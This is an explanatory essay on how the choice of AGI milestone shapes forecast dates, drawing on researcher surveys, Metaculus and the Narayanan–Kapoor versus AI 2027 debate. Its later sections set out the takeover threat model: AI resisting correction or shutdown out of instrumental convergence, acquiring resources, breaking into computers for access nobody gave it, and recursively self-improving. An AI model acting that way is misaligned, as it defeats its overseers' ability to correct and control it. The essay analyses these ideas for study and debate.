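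The analysis also traces the claim's persuasiveness to the phrase "a well-educated adult," which sounds like the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use. Their standard requires a match in every domain, but the claim drops that requirement. Defenders can answer that the stricter definitions set the bar too high and exclude systems that already do much of what educated adults are paid to do. Aguilera Briones accepts that this has force, but he regards it as an argument for choosing a different definition, which people should do openly before they announce a verdict.

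The proposal has serious weaknesses, some of which he acknowledges. He chose the definitions, grouped them, rated them and invented the test claim. No independent raters have tried to reproduce his ratings. When he regrouped the definitions to test his main finding, he designed the new groups too. He also built the criteria only for public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived. A government that wanted early warning of danger might prefer a vaguer definition, even if it produced some false alarms.

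His evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is already out of date. The claim failed under Chollet's approach because of poor puzzle scores, which Astra has since surpassed, and the procedure doesn't specify whether to use Astra's 62.7% or its 99.9%. Agreement would also be hard to get now because OpenAI, Marcus and everyone else involved can see which rules would favour them. Any agreement would therefore have to concern a future model whose results nobody knows.

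Even then, the procedure might not identify a best definition. Aguilera Briones gives the ten-domain definition and Chollet's approach identical ratings on all five questions. A model that solved nearly every new puzzle but could not remember last week's conversation would do extremely well on Chollet's test and fail the ten-domain definition, and the ratings would give no reason to prefer either result.

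## How the choice of milestone changes forecast dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. Forecasts of when machines would outperform people at everything therefore differed by 69 years depending on which question the researchers saw.

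The HLMI question was about when unaided machines would do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, and the other was about when machines "could be built" to do the same for every occupation. Both included instructions to disregard cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

Most comparisons of AI forecasts mix differences between questions with differences between people. This comparison largely avoids that problem because the researchers randomly assigned respondents to the questions, as a flow chart in the preprint shows (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The HLMI forecast is based on 1,714 answers and the full-automation forecast on 774. With groups that large, random assignment is very unlikely to have put most of the optimists in one group and most of the sceptics in the other.

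The gap is puzzling because jobs are made of tasks. If machines could do every task in an accounting department better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what would be left for the accountants. "Every task" seems broad enough to include running the department for a year, as well as the smaller tasks involved. HLMI should therefore bring full automation, or something very close to it. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it. The gap is much smaller for the 10% dates, which are 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

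### Possible explanations for the 69 years

One explanation for the later date is that full automation, as Sarma and colleagues write, "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey's wording contradicts this, since the question is about machines that "could be built" and respondents are told not to think about adoption.

Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Grace and colleagues mention this possibility in their preprint, which came up when they tested the questions, and add that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. So 2116 may partly reflect expectations about deployment, even though the milestone doesn't include it. But adoption would have to be very slow to explain the whole 69-year gap. American manufacturing took two to four decades to benefit from electricity, although replacing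 every worker is harder than raising productivity.

Only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people who expected a war or an economic collapse might have given later dates for full automation. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that when researchers were asked for the chance of each milestone within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation. For disruption alone to explain that difference, they would have to see about a 93% chance that a disruption would stop AI from reaching the milestone within 20 years. The mean answers, 34.7% and 12.3%, would still require a chance of about 65%.

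The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before estimating when all occupations could be automated, respondents estimated dates for four specific jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated when machines could do it. They most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who reads "every task" without a particular task in mind.

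Much of the gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation may come from how carefully people think about the word "every", rather than from any difference between tasks and occupations. The survey can't confirm this, because everyone who dated full automation had answered the same questions first. An experiment could test it by asking some people to name the hardest task before they date HLMI. If that moved their dates decades later, it would support this explanation.

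### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues also randomly varied how they asked the question. Half the respondents gave the number of years until each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that each milestone would be feasible within set numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40.

Given the same definition of HLMI, people asked for years forecast a 50% chance of it within 17 years, while people asked for probabilities forecast a 50% chance within 34. People asked for probabilities also gave later dates in the earlier surveys in the series. Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally, and their published date of 2047 lies between the two.

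The gap between HLMI and full automation appears whether respondents gave years or probabilities, so the form of the question does not explain it. In Adamczewski's figures, among respondents who gave years, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for full automation within 50 years.

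The forecast dates also depend on how researchers combine the answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. This method produced the dates 2047 and 2116. News reports often treat them as the median researcher's forecasts, but they are not medians of individual answers.

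For full automation, few respondents gave forecasts close to this average. Adamczewski found that for the years 2080 and 2100, the curves form two large clusters, one giving a probability near zero and the other near certainty. Suppose five researchers are sure machines will be able to do every job by 2070 and five are sure this won't happen before 2300. Their average probability is 50% throughout the years between, although none of them thinks the chances are even.

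Adamczewski prefers to take the median of the curves and merge the two milestones, which gives a 50% chance of automating "all tasks or occupations" by 2073. He found that other writers reported the HLMI date far more widely than the full-automation date. A merged figure makes it harder to pick whichever result suits an argument. He is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. Merging makes sense if the two questions imperfectly measure the same event, but readers who see only 2073 won't learn that a change of wording can move the date by decades.

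### The same questions from 2016 to 2024

Researchers have now asked both questions in four surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that respondents to the 2016 survey expected full automation in 122 years. Grace and colleagues now give the date from that survey as 2136. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

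| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Between 2016 and 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier. The smallest gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation is almost three times as large. A reader who compared the 2016 date for HLMI with the 2024 date for full automation would wrongly conclude that researchers had become more pessimistic about progress, even though both dates had moved much earlier.

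The 2024 survey is less current than its publication date suggests. According to Portfolio, the researchers collected the answers in December 2024, had a response rate of 10%, and included 1,580 respondents in the analysis. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because the survey recruits from conferences where those companies publish less and less. The researchers still don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the framing of the questions may contribute.

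A fall in the date for one milestone is better evidence of changing opinion than a difference between surveys that use the same label for different milestones. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013. Their survey also used the term "HLMI", but required machines only to do most human professions as well as a typical human. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, 21 years before the 2016 survey's date of 2061, which was based on a stricter definition. The looser definition probably accounts for some of the difference. But many of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised, and a long tail of late answers put the mean at 2081, later than the 2016 survey's date.

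Müller and Bostrom also describe a small survey by Baum and colleagues that comes closer to isolating the effect of the definition. Its 21 respondents, all at a 2009 conference on AGI, gave a 50% chance of AI passing the exams of a nine-year-old by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. These dates come in a sensible order, and the same people put the hardest milestone 15 years after the easiest. However, 21 enthusiasts are weak evidence of what other researchers think.

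### Forecasts in 2026 and their definitions

The best-known public forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions for accuracy. It has separate questions for a "weakly general" AI and the "first general" AI, and each requires a single system to pass four tests.

The weaker milestone requires a system to pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger milestone requires it to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer questions in many academic subjects, and solve programming problems like those used in job interviews. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecast dates of August 2028 for the weaker milestone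 and October 2032 for the stronger one.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts. The institute defines AGI as an AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions, gave 2047.

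| Milestone | What it requires | Central forecast | Who answered, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Four set tests, none with a robot | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | Four harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | AI researchers, December 2024 |
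| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Expert panel, April to May 2026 |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 | AI researchers, December 2024 |

The definitions explain part of this range. Passing four tests is easier than doing every task in the economy, and within Metaculus the harder set of tests has the later date. But harder milestones don't always have later dates. HLMI includes plumbing and surgery, while the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone leaves out mainly physical jobs, yet HLMI has the earlier date, from a survey more than a year older. The institute's standard is higher in one respect, because it compares machines with better workers. Still, the definitions alone probably don't explain this order. Different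 people answered the two questions, and the HLMI figure assumes that no disaster interrupts science.

Forecasts for all these milestones can also shift together. Sarma and colleagues note that the Metaculus forecasts fell from about 50 years away to about five, even for the question that requires a robot. If the criteria stayed the same, the choice of definition can't explain that fall.

A survey by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 shows that a looser definition can make a milestone look much closer. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of the 103 researchers who answered said that AGI already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence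 exists. The sample is small, but most respondents put AGI well before the 2042 date for HLMI. The survey's definition requires only "a wide range" of tasks, so a system can meet it despite failures that "every task" would rule out.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses as its milestone an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates when such an AI will arrive partly from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. He used to set the threshold at tasks that take three years and now sets it at one year.

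Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for the length of task that AI can complete. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. This brings the automated coder forward by six to seven months at a constant pace, and by less if the doublings speed up. Kokotajlo still expects the automated coder to replace all the programmers, but he changed his mind about how long a task an AI must be able to finish before it can do so. Someone who saw only the new date might conclude that he now expected faster progress.

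### When a forecast assumes that the milestone will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so it is earlier than the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

Take a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median date of 2050. She thinks that half of the 80% falls before 2050, so her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. To reach 50%, she needs another 10 percentage points. In general, if q is the chance of arrival before 2100 and F(t) is the chance of arrival by year t given that it happens before 2100, the overall median is the year in which

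q × F(t) = 0.5

With q = 0.8, F(t) has to be 0.625. The year depends on how she spreads the remaining 40 points between 2050 and 2100. If she spreads them evenly, each year adds 0.8 points and she reaches 50% in mid-2062. If she thinks AGI is more likely in the 2050s than in the 2090s, she reaches 50% earlier, but still after 2050.

The correction grows quickly as q falls. At q = 0.6, F(t) has to be 0.83, and with an even spread, the overall median is around 2083. If q is below 0.5, she has no overall median before 2100, even though her conditional median could still be 2050.

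The 80% and the 2050 are medians from separate questions, so together they only roughly describe the panel. The expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other. To find the panel's overall median, the institute would first have to combine each expert's two answers.

### Splitting a gap between two forecasters

If one person expects AGI in 2032 and another expects it in 2060, but they define it differently, some of the 28-year gap may come from the definitions. To find out how much, one needs to know what date each person would give under the other's definition.

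*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how much one person's forecast date can depend on the milestone. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 50% chance of this by 2034. It then gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that. Adding the two figures puts the second milestone at about 2044, though medians don't add up exactly. For comparison, the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, but the post argues that AI has so far spread faster.

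Now take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who each date both milestones.

| | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI does half of those jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2032 | 2037 |
| Ben | 2040 | 2060 |

Ana calls the first milestone AGI and Ben calls the second one AGI, so in public they disagree by 28 years. Write D(person, milestone) for a date. The gap then splits into two parts:

D(Ben, does) − D(Ana, could) = [D(Ana, does) − D(Ana, could)] + [D(Ben, does) − D(Ana, does)]

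Changing Ana's definition moves her forecast by 5 years (the first bracket). Once both people use the same definition, their forecasts still differ by 23 years (the second bracket). On this calculation, the definitions account for less than a fifth of the gap.

One could equally start by comparing Ana's and Ben's forecasts under her definition. The forecasts then differ by 8 years, and switching Ben to his own definition adds another 20. In this order, the difference in definitions accounts for more than two thirds of the same 28-year gap.

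Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because Ana expects businesses to need 5 years to put the technology to use, while Ben expects them to need 20. That 15-year disagreement is about the economy, and it affects the dates only when the milestone involves use. The first calculation counts it as a difference between people, and the second counts it as an effect of the definition. Averaging them would give a single answer, 12.5 years for the definitions and 15.5 for the people, but it would hide what Ana and Ben most need to discuss. The order of the steps matters unless changing the definition moves both forecasts by the same amount.

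Public arguments about AI timelines usually provide only two of the four dates in such a table. October 2032 from Metaculus and 2050 from the expert panel are one example. Metaculus users haven't dated the institute's milestone as a group, and the panel's 2050 date applies only to that milestone. The experts and superforecasters answered the same question and their dates were only three years apart, but this doesn't show how far the experts would differ from Metaculus users.

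The survey of AI researchers provides better evidence because random assignment makes its two groups comparable. Among respondents who supplied years, changing the milestone from HLMI to full automation moved the median 50% date from 20 years away to 70. Respondents also differed widely about each milestone, and as with Ana and Ben, the size of the disagreement depended on the milestone. According to Adamczewski, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 years for full automation.

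Researchers may not realise how much they disagree with each other. Of the survey respondents who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will arrive, 44% said "Not much" and only 10% said "A lot". A shared definition would remove the 50-year shift, but a researcher who expects HLMI in 7 years and one who expects it in 50 would still disagree. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

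### Forecasting narrower milestones

Some of this confusion goes away if people forecast events that anyone can check. The 2023 survey included 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop, or building a payment-processing website from scratch. Respondents expected most of them to be feasible for AI within ten years. Forecasters who are wrong about these tasks can find out and adjust, which they won't be able to do with a forecast of full automation in 2116.

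Forecasts for these tasks have also been steadier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Over the same period, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date moved 48 years earlier. Part of the reason is that most of the tasks were already expected soon, so their dates had less room to move. But it is hard to believe that one year's news justified changing the forecast for all jobs by 48 years and the forecasts for individual tasks by so little.

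The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wants to. This makes feasibility harder to check than it seems. If nobody has demonstrated a laundry-folding robot of the required quality, the reason may be that nobody can build one or that nobody thinks it is worth the money. A milestone that requires a public demonstration avoids this ambiguity, but its date depends partly on what companies choose to demonstrate.

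The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by around 2050. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematicians accept the proof, the milestone will have arrived about 24 years before the 50% date. One early success doesn't refute a forecast that gave some chance to early dates, but several would be good evidence that AI researchers underestimate the pace of progress, and a reason to distrust their later dates for HLMI too.

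Sarma and colleagues suggest using observable events to decide when governments should revise their plans. Their examples include an AI that completes several-week software projects by itself and the automation of more than half of AI research. The first is fairly easy to check, but the second has the same counting problems as broader definitions, since half of AI research could mean half the hours, half the tasks or half the discoveries.

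The main objection to narrow milestones is that they may miss what people care about. Metaculus's "weakly general" milestone requires a single system to pass four particular tests. One is learning the game Montezuma's Revenge, which is not an ability people worry about. In July 2026, Metaculus users still put this milestone two years away, although AI systems were already doing research-level mathematics. The question can stay open because no single system has taken all four tests, or because nobody has organised the right kind of Turing test, so the forecast date may depend more on the tests than on the progress of AI.

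People may also agree on the narrow milestones but disagree about what follows. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at coding, then at mathematics and eventually at developing AI, until it became an autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. A forecasting tournament limited to coding and mathematics would not have revealed this disagreement.

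Conditional questions can connect the two kinds of milestone. A forecaster could estimate when AI will complete a month-long software project unaided, and then the chance that AI will do most of the work of AI research within five years of that date. Anyone can check the first forecast within a few years. The second shows how much the forecaster thinks the narrow milestone matters, and two people who agree on the date can still give very different probabilities.

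## What milestone definitions assume about danger

Many people care when AGI will arrive because they expect the world to become much more dangerous soon afterwards. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning, which comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone builds an AI system that reaches the milestone.
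2. AI then rapidly improves itself, or designs better successors, until it is far more capable than people.
3. It gains enough power to affect the whole world.
4. Its goals conflict with human interests, because people find it very hard to specify exactly what they want.
5. People try to correct the AI or shut it down, and fail.
6. Humanity therefore loses control of its future, and may die out.

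The standard illustration of the problem with goals is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The expectation that people will fail to shut the AI down comes partly from the "instrumental convergence thesis", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goal.

A definition can build in one of these premises without argument. Someone who asks what will happen "once we have superintelligence" has skipped the premise about rapid improvement, because Bostrom's definition puts the system far beyond people. It presumably covers strategy, persuasion and computer security, so it also makes a failure of control seem much more plausible. Someone who defines AGI as a match for a well-educated adult has assumed neither rapid improvement nor a failure of control, since governments routinely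 deal with clever, uncooperative adults.

| Milestone | Far beyond human ability? | Great power? | Goals that conflict with ours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI as a well-educated adult | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's AGI | No | Partly, since it is "highly autonomous" | No |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Not necessarily, but better than workers at every task, including AI research | No | No |
| "Powerful AI" | Partly | Partly, since it has internet access and can run as millions of copies | No |
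| Transformative AI | No | A huge effect, possibly under human control | No |
| Superintelligence | Yes | No | No |

No definition in the table mentions goals, so meeting one isn't enough to show that an AI would be dangerous. People who find it obvious that a superintelligence would be catastrophic are also assuming something about its goals.

"Superintelligence" also has more than one meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, while Bostrom compares it with humans and doesn't mention organisations. The difference matters because governments and companies, rather than individuals, would have to control a dangerous AI. A system that could outthink any one person but not a government arguably meets Bostrom's definition, but anyone arguing that it is dangerous would still have to explain why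 the government couldn't stop it.

### Why fully automated AI research might be a turning point

The idea of rapid self-improvement goes back to I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement (the mechanism) from an intelligence explosion (the process it would drive) and a singularity (the hypothetical end state). Self-improvement is recursive only if it makes the system better at improving, as when an AI gets better at designing AI rather than at playing chess.

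AI research is therefore a special task, and there is a good argument for planning around the point at which AI can do all of it. Suppose AI takes over part of the research and does it a hundred times as fast as people, who still do the rest at their old speed. If f is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/100)

| Share that AI takes over | Overall speed-up |
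|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

People remain the bottleneck until all the work is automated. Automating the last 1% doubles the speed, so automation could advance steadily for years but have most of its effect in the final months. Anyone who waited for dramatic effects would then have very little time to prepare.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate AI research from end to end. If it does, he writes in *Import AI 455* (2026), "we will cross a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future." The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that if AI systems fully build their own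 successors, any weakness in how people secure and monitor those systems matters much more.

Whether faster research leads to an explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose AI's research ability doubles in the first year after the milestone. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take about four and a half years if each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten years if every doubling takes a year, and 33 years if each takes 25% longer than the one before. None of the definitions in the table settles which of these would happen.

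Genewein and colleagues consider the accelerating case possible, but they call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption. In finite systems, something usually slows growth long before it becomes infinite, and nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. They conclude that a series of large changes may be more likely than a single transformative step at human-level AGI.

The speed-up formula also shows a weak point in the argument for a threshold. If 5% of research time is spent waiting for experiments or real-world data, and AI can't shorten the wait, the overall speed-up can't exceed 20 times, however good the AI researchers are. Two people who agree that AI will soon match every human researcher could still disagree about how much of research time is unavoidable waiting, and so about how large the speed-up could be.

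This argument supports a narrower milestone than AGI. A system that matched a well-educated adult in everything might still be a mediocre AI researcher, and excelling at AI research might not require everyday skills such as making coffee. The AI Futures Project's automated coder fits the argument better. A company's managers could say whether they would rather lose their human engineers or the AI, but even if they chose to keep the AI, they might still depend on people to decide which experiments to run.

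### The case that AGI is not a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it is a mistake to organise plans around AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its use had immediate consequences. They argue that AGI has neither property. When OpenAI released its model o3, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw marginal improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that businesses and governments have no reason to act differently if a company announces AGI.

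This follows from the broader view of AI they set out a month earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They mean that a new technology changes society only after people have built products with it, retrained workers and rewritten laws. Narayanan says in a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that this will take decades, although he calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about.

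Some critics of milestone definitions distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. Capability is the system's own ability to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the world, which depends on what people let the system do. These critics point out that Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" mixes the two. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and telling people what to do are powers that someone has to grant. If people can withhold power from an AI however capable it is, there is no critical point at which control becomes impossible.

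The same distinction complicates OpenAI's definition, "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so the definition describes the state of the world, and nobody can check it by testing a system in a laboratory. If an AI were doing most valuable work, people would already have given it a great deal of power, so on this reading the definition includes part of the premise about power.

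Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute what "human ability" means. In a guide to their views, published in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe an exchange with Scott Alexander, who helped write the rival forecast *AI 2027*. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they think his reply misses the point. An AI could therefore be superhuman compared with an unaided person but no better than a team that uses AI.

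One objection is that people can choose to withhold power from AI but may not, especially if a rival gains by granting it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, as with self-driving cars, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. A harder objection is that some capabilities are ways of getting power. An AI that is good enough at breaking into computers may obtain access that nobody gave it. The distinction between capability and power shows that a high test score doesn't prove an AI has power, but it doesn't show that AI will be easy to control.

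Another critic argues in *AI is not normal technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies. AI could spread as gradually as electricity did and still differ from it by helping to design its own successor.

Narayanan's position on self-improvement seems to have softened. In 2025, O'Reilly quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it arrived, would follow the usual patterns. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he described his framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still maintains that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In their 2025 essay, he and Kapoor had already called for early warning systems for self-improvement, but noted that definitions of AGI don't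 capture it, so AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improvement.

### What the two camps accept about "strong AGI"

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and co-writers including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland looked for points of agreement between the two camps. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on *AI 2027* and expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade.

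Both camps use "strong AGI" to mean AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best humans. Such systems can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Given this definition, they accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that things will not be normal at all if people develop and deploy it within the next decade. They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably act on human values, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

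Several large disagreements remain in the Asterisk essay:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | The *AI 2027* group |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI come about? | Through slow feedback from use in the real world | From current developments, speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research |
| When? | Not soon; for at least 50 years, people will beat the best AI at many jobs | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
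| What would limit self-improvement? | Bottlenecks outside the AI, such as a lack of real-world data | They expect rapid gains in capability |
| How can people keep control? | Mostly through safeguards that work even if the AI has the wrong goals | By giving the AI the right goals, because other safeguards will fail as it becomes superhuman |

These are mostly disagreements about the world, and a better definition would not remove them. The essay does show that both sides agree strong AGI would be a radical break if it arrived soon. Narayanan and Kapoor can easily accept this because they think strong AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon. The claim also follows largely from the definition. If a system can by definition learn new jobs as well as the best people, the workers it replaces can't count on moving to jobs it hasn't learned, which is how people adapted to earlier machines.

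Even "strong AGI" doesn't mean quite the same thing to both camps. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a joint property of a system and its environment, so no company could have strong AGI unused in a laboratory. The *AI 2027* group expects AI companies to build it first and the effects to follow. Both sides say that strong AGI would be a radical break, but Narayanan and Kapoor are imagining a system that people have already integrated into the world.

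The two camps also agree about much of the evidence people cite in arguments over AGI. Both thought AI might achieve top scores on most existing tests, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't favour either side. The camps disagree about how much such scores reveal about real work.

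Kokotajlo has since moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. These dates aren't directly comparable with his earlier date of 2030 for strong AGI, a much more demanding milestone.

### Values inside a technical word

Other critics object that any definition of AGI involves a judgment about what is worth doing. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Health" is another example, because calling someone healthy reports facts about their body and also judges its condition to be good. Similarly, whoever defines AGI decides which abilities are worth counting.

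OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. Managing a hedge fund would presumably count, but raising one's own children would not. Mustafa Suleyman has proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine can enter an average American home and make coffee. An AI might pass either test and fail the other, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no purely technical fact determines which is the better test of intelligence. They don't regard these value judgments as a flaw, but they want people to state them openly and many more people to take part in making them.

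The AI Now Institute, which focuses on who benefits from the term AGI, calls it "the argument to end all other arguments" because its promised benefits are so large and vague that they can justify almost any harm or expense. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed worries about data centres' effects on the climate because people won't coordinate to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, AGI offers the best chance of solving it. The institute contends that warnings about existential risk have a similar effect, because they also portray AI as all-powerful and encourage an arms race.

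That last claim needs better evidence. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument and find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the rise in AI investment. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have increased both investment and concern. The institute also cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. But if "AGI" is as unclear as the institute maintains, it is hard to know what those researchers considered unlikely.

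Blili-Hamelin and others went further in a 2025 paper, *Stop Treating “AGI” as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. If researchers dropped AGI as a goal, they could pursue specific goals that are easier to assess. For example, a laboratory that set out to detect a particular cancer earlier would know whether it had succeeded, and patients could say whether the goal was worth pursuing.

The best reply to critics of the term "AGI" is that generality itself may be what researchers want, or what the public has reason to fear. A list of separate goals could miss the danger of a single system that can achieve all of them and switch between them without help. Value-laden words can also be useful. Doctors, for example, study health without agreeing on exactly what it is. If critics gave up the word, companies would probably keep building general systems, and the critics would have no convenient name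 for what they oppose. These points justify keeping a word for the subject, but they don't show that AGI is a good target for research, since people can warn about a vaguely defined danger without making it their goal.

### Dangers that don't depend on AGI

Much of the risk from AI doesn't depend on reaching AGI or superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues separate the argument about conflicting goals, which typically assumes one of those milestones, from accidents and deliberate misuse. In one experiment they describe, researchers took an AI system that was designed to find medicines and lacked nearly all other human abilities, and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

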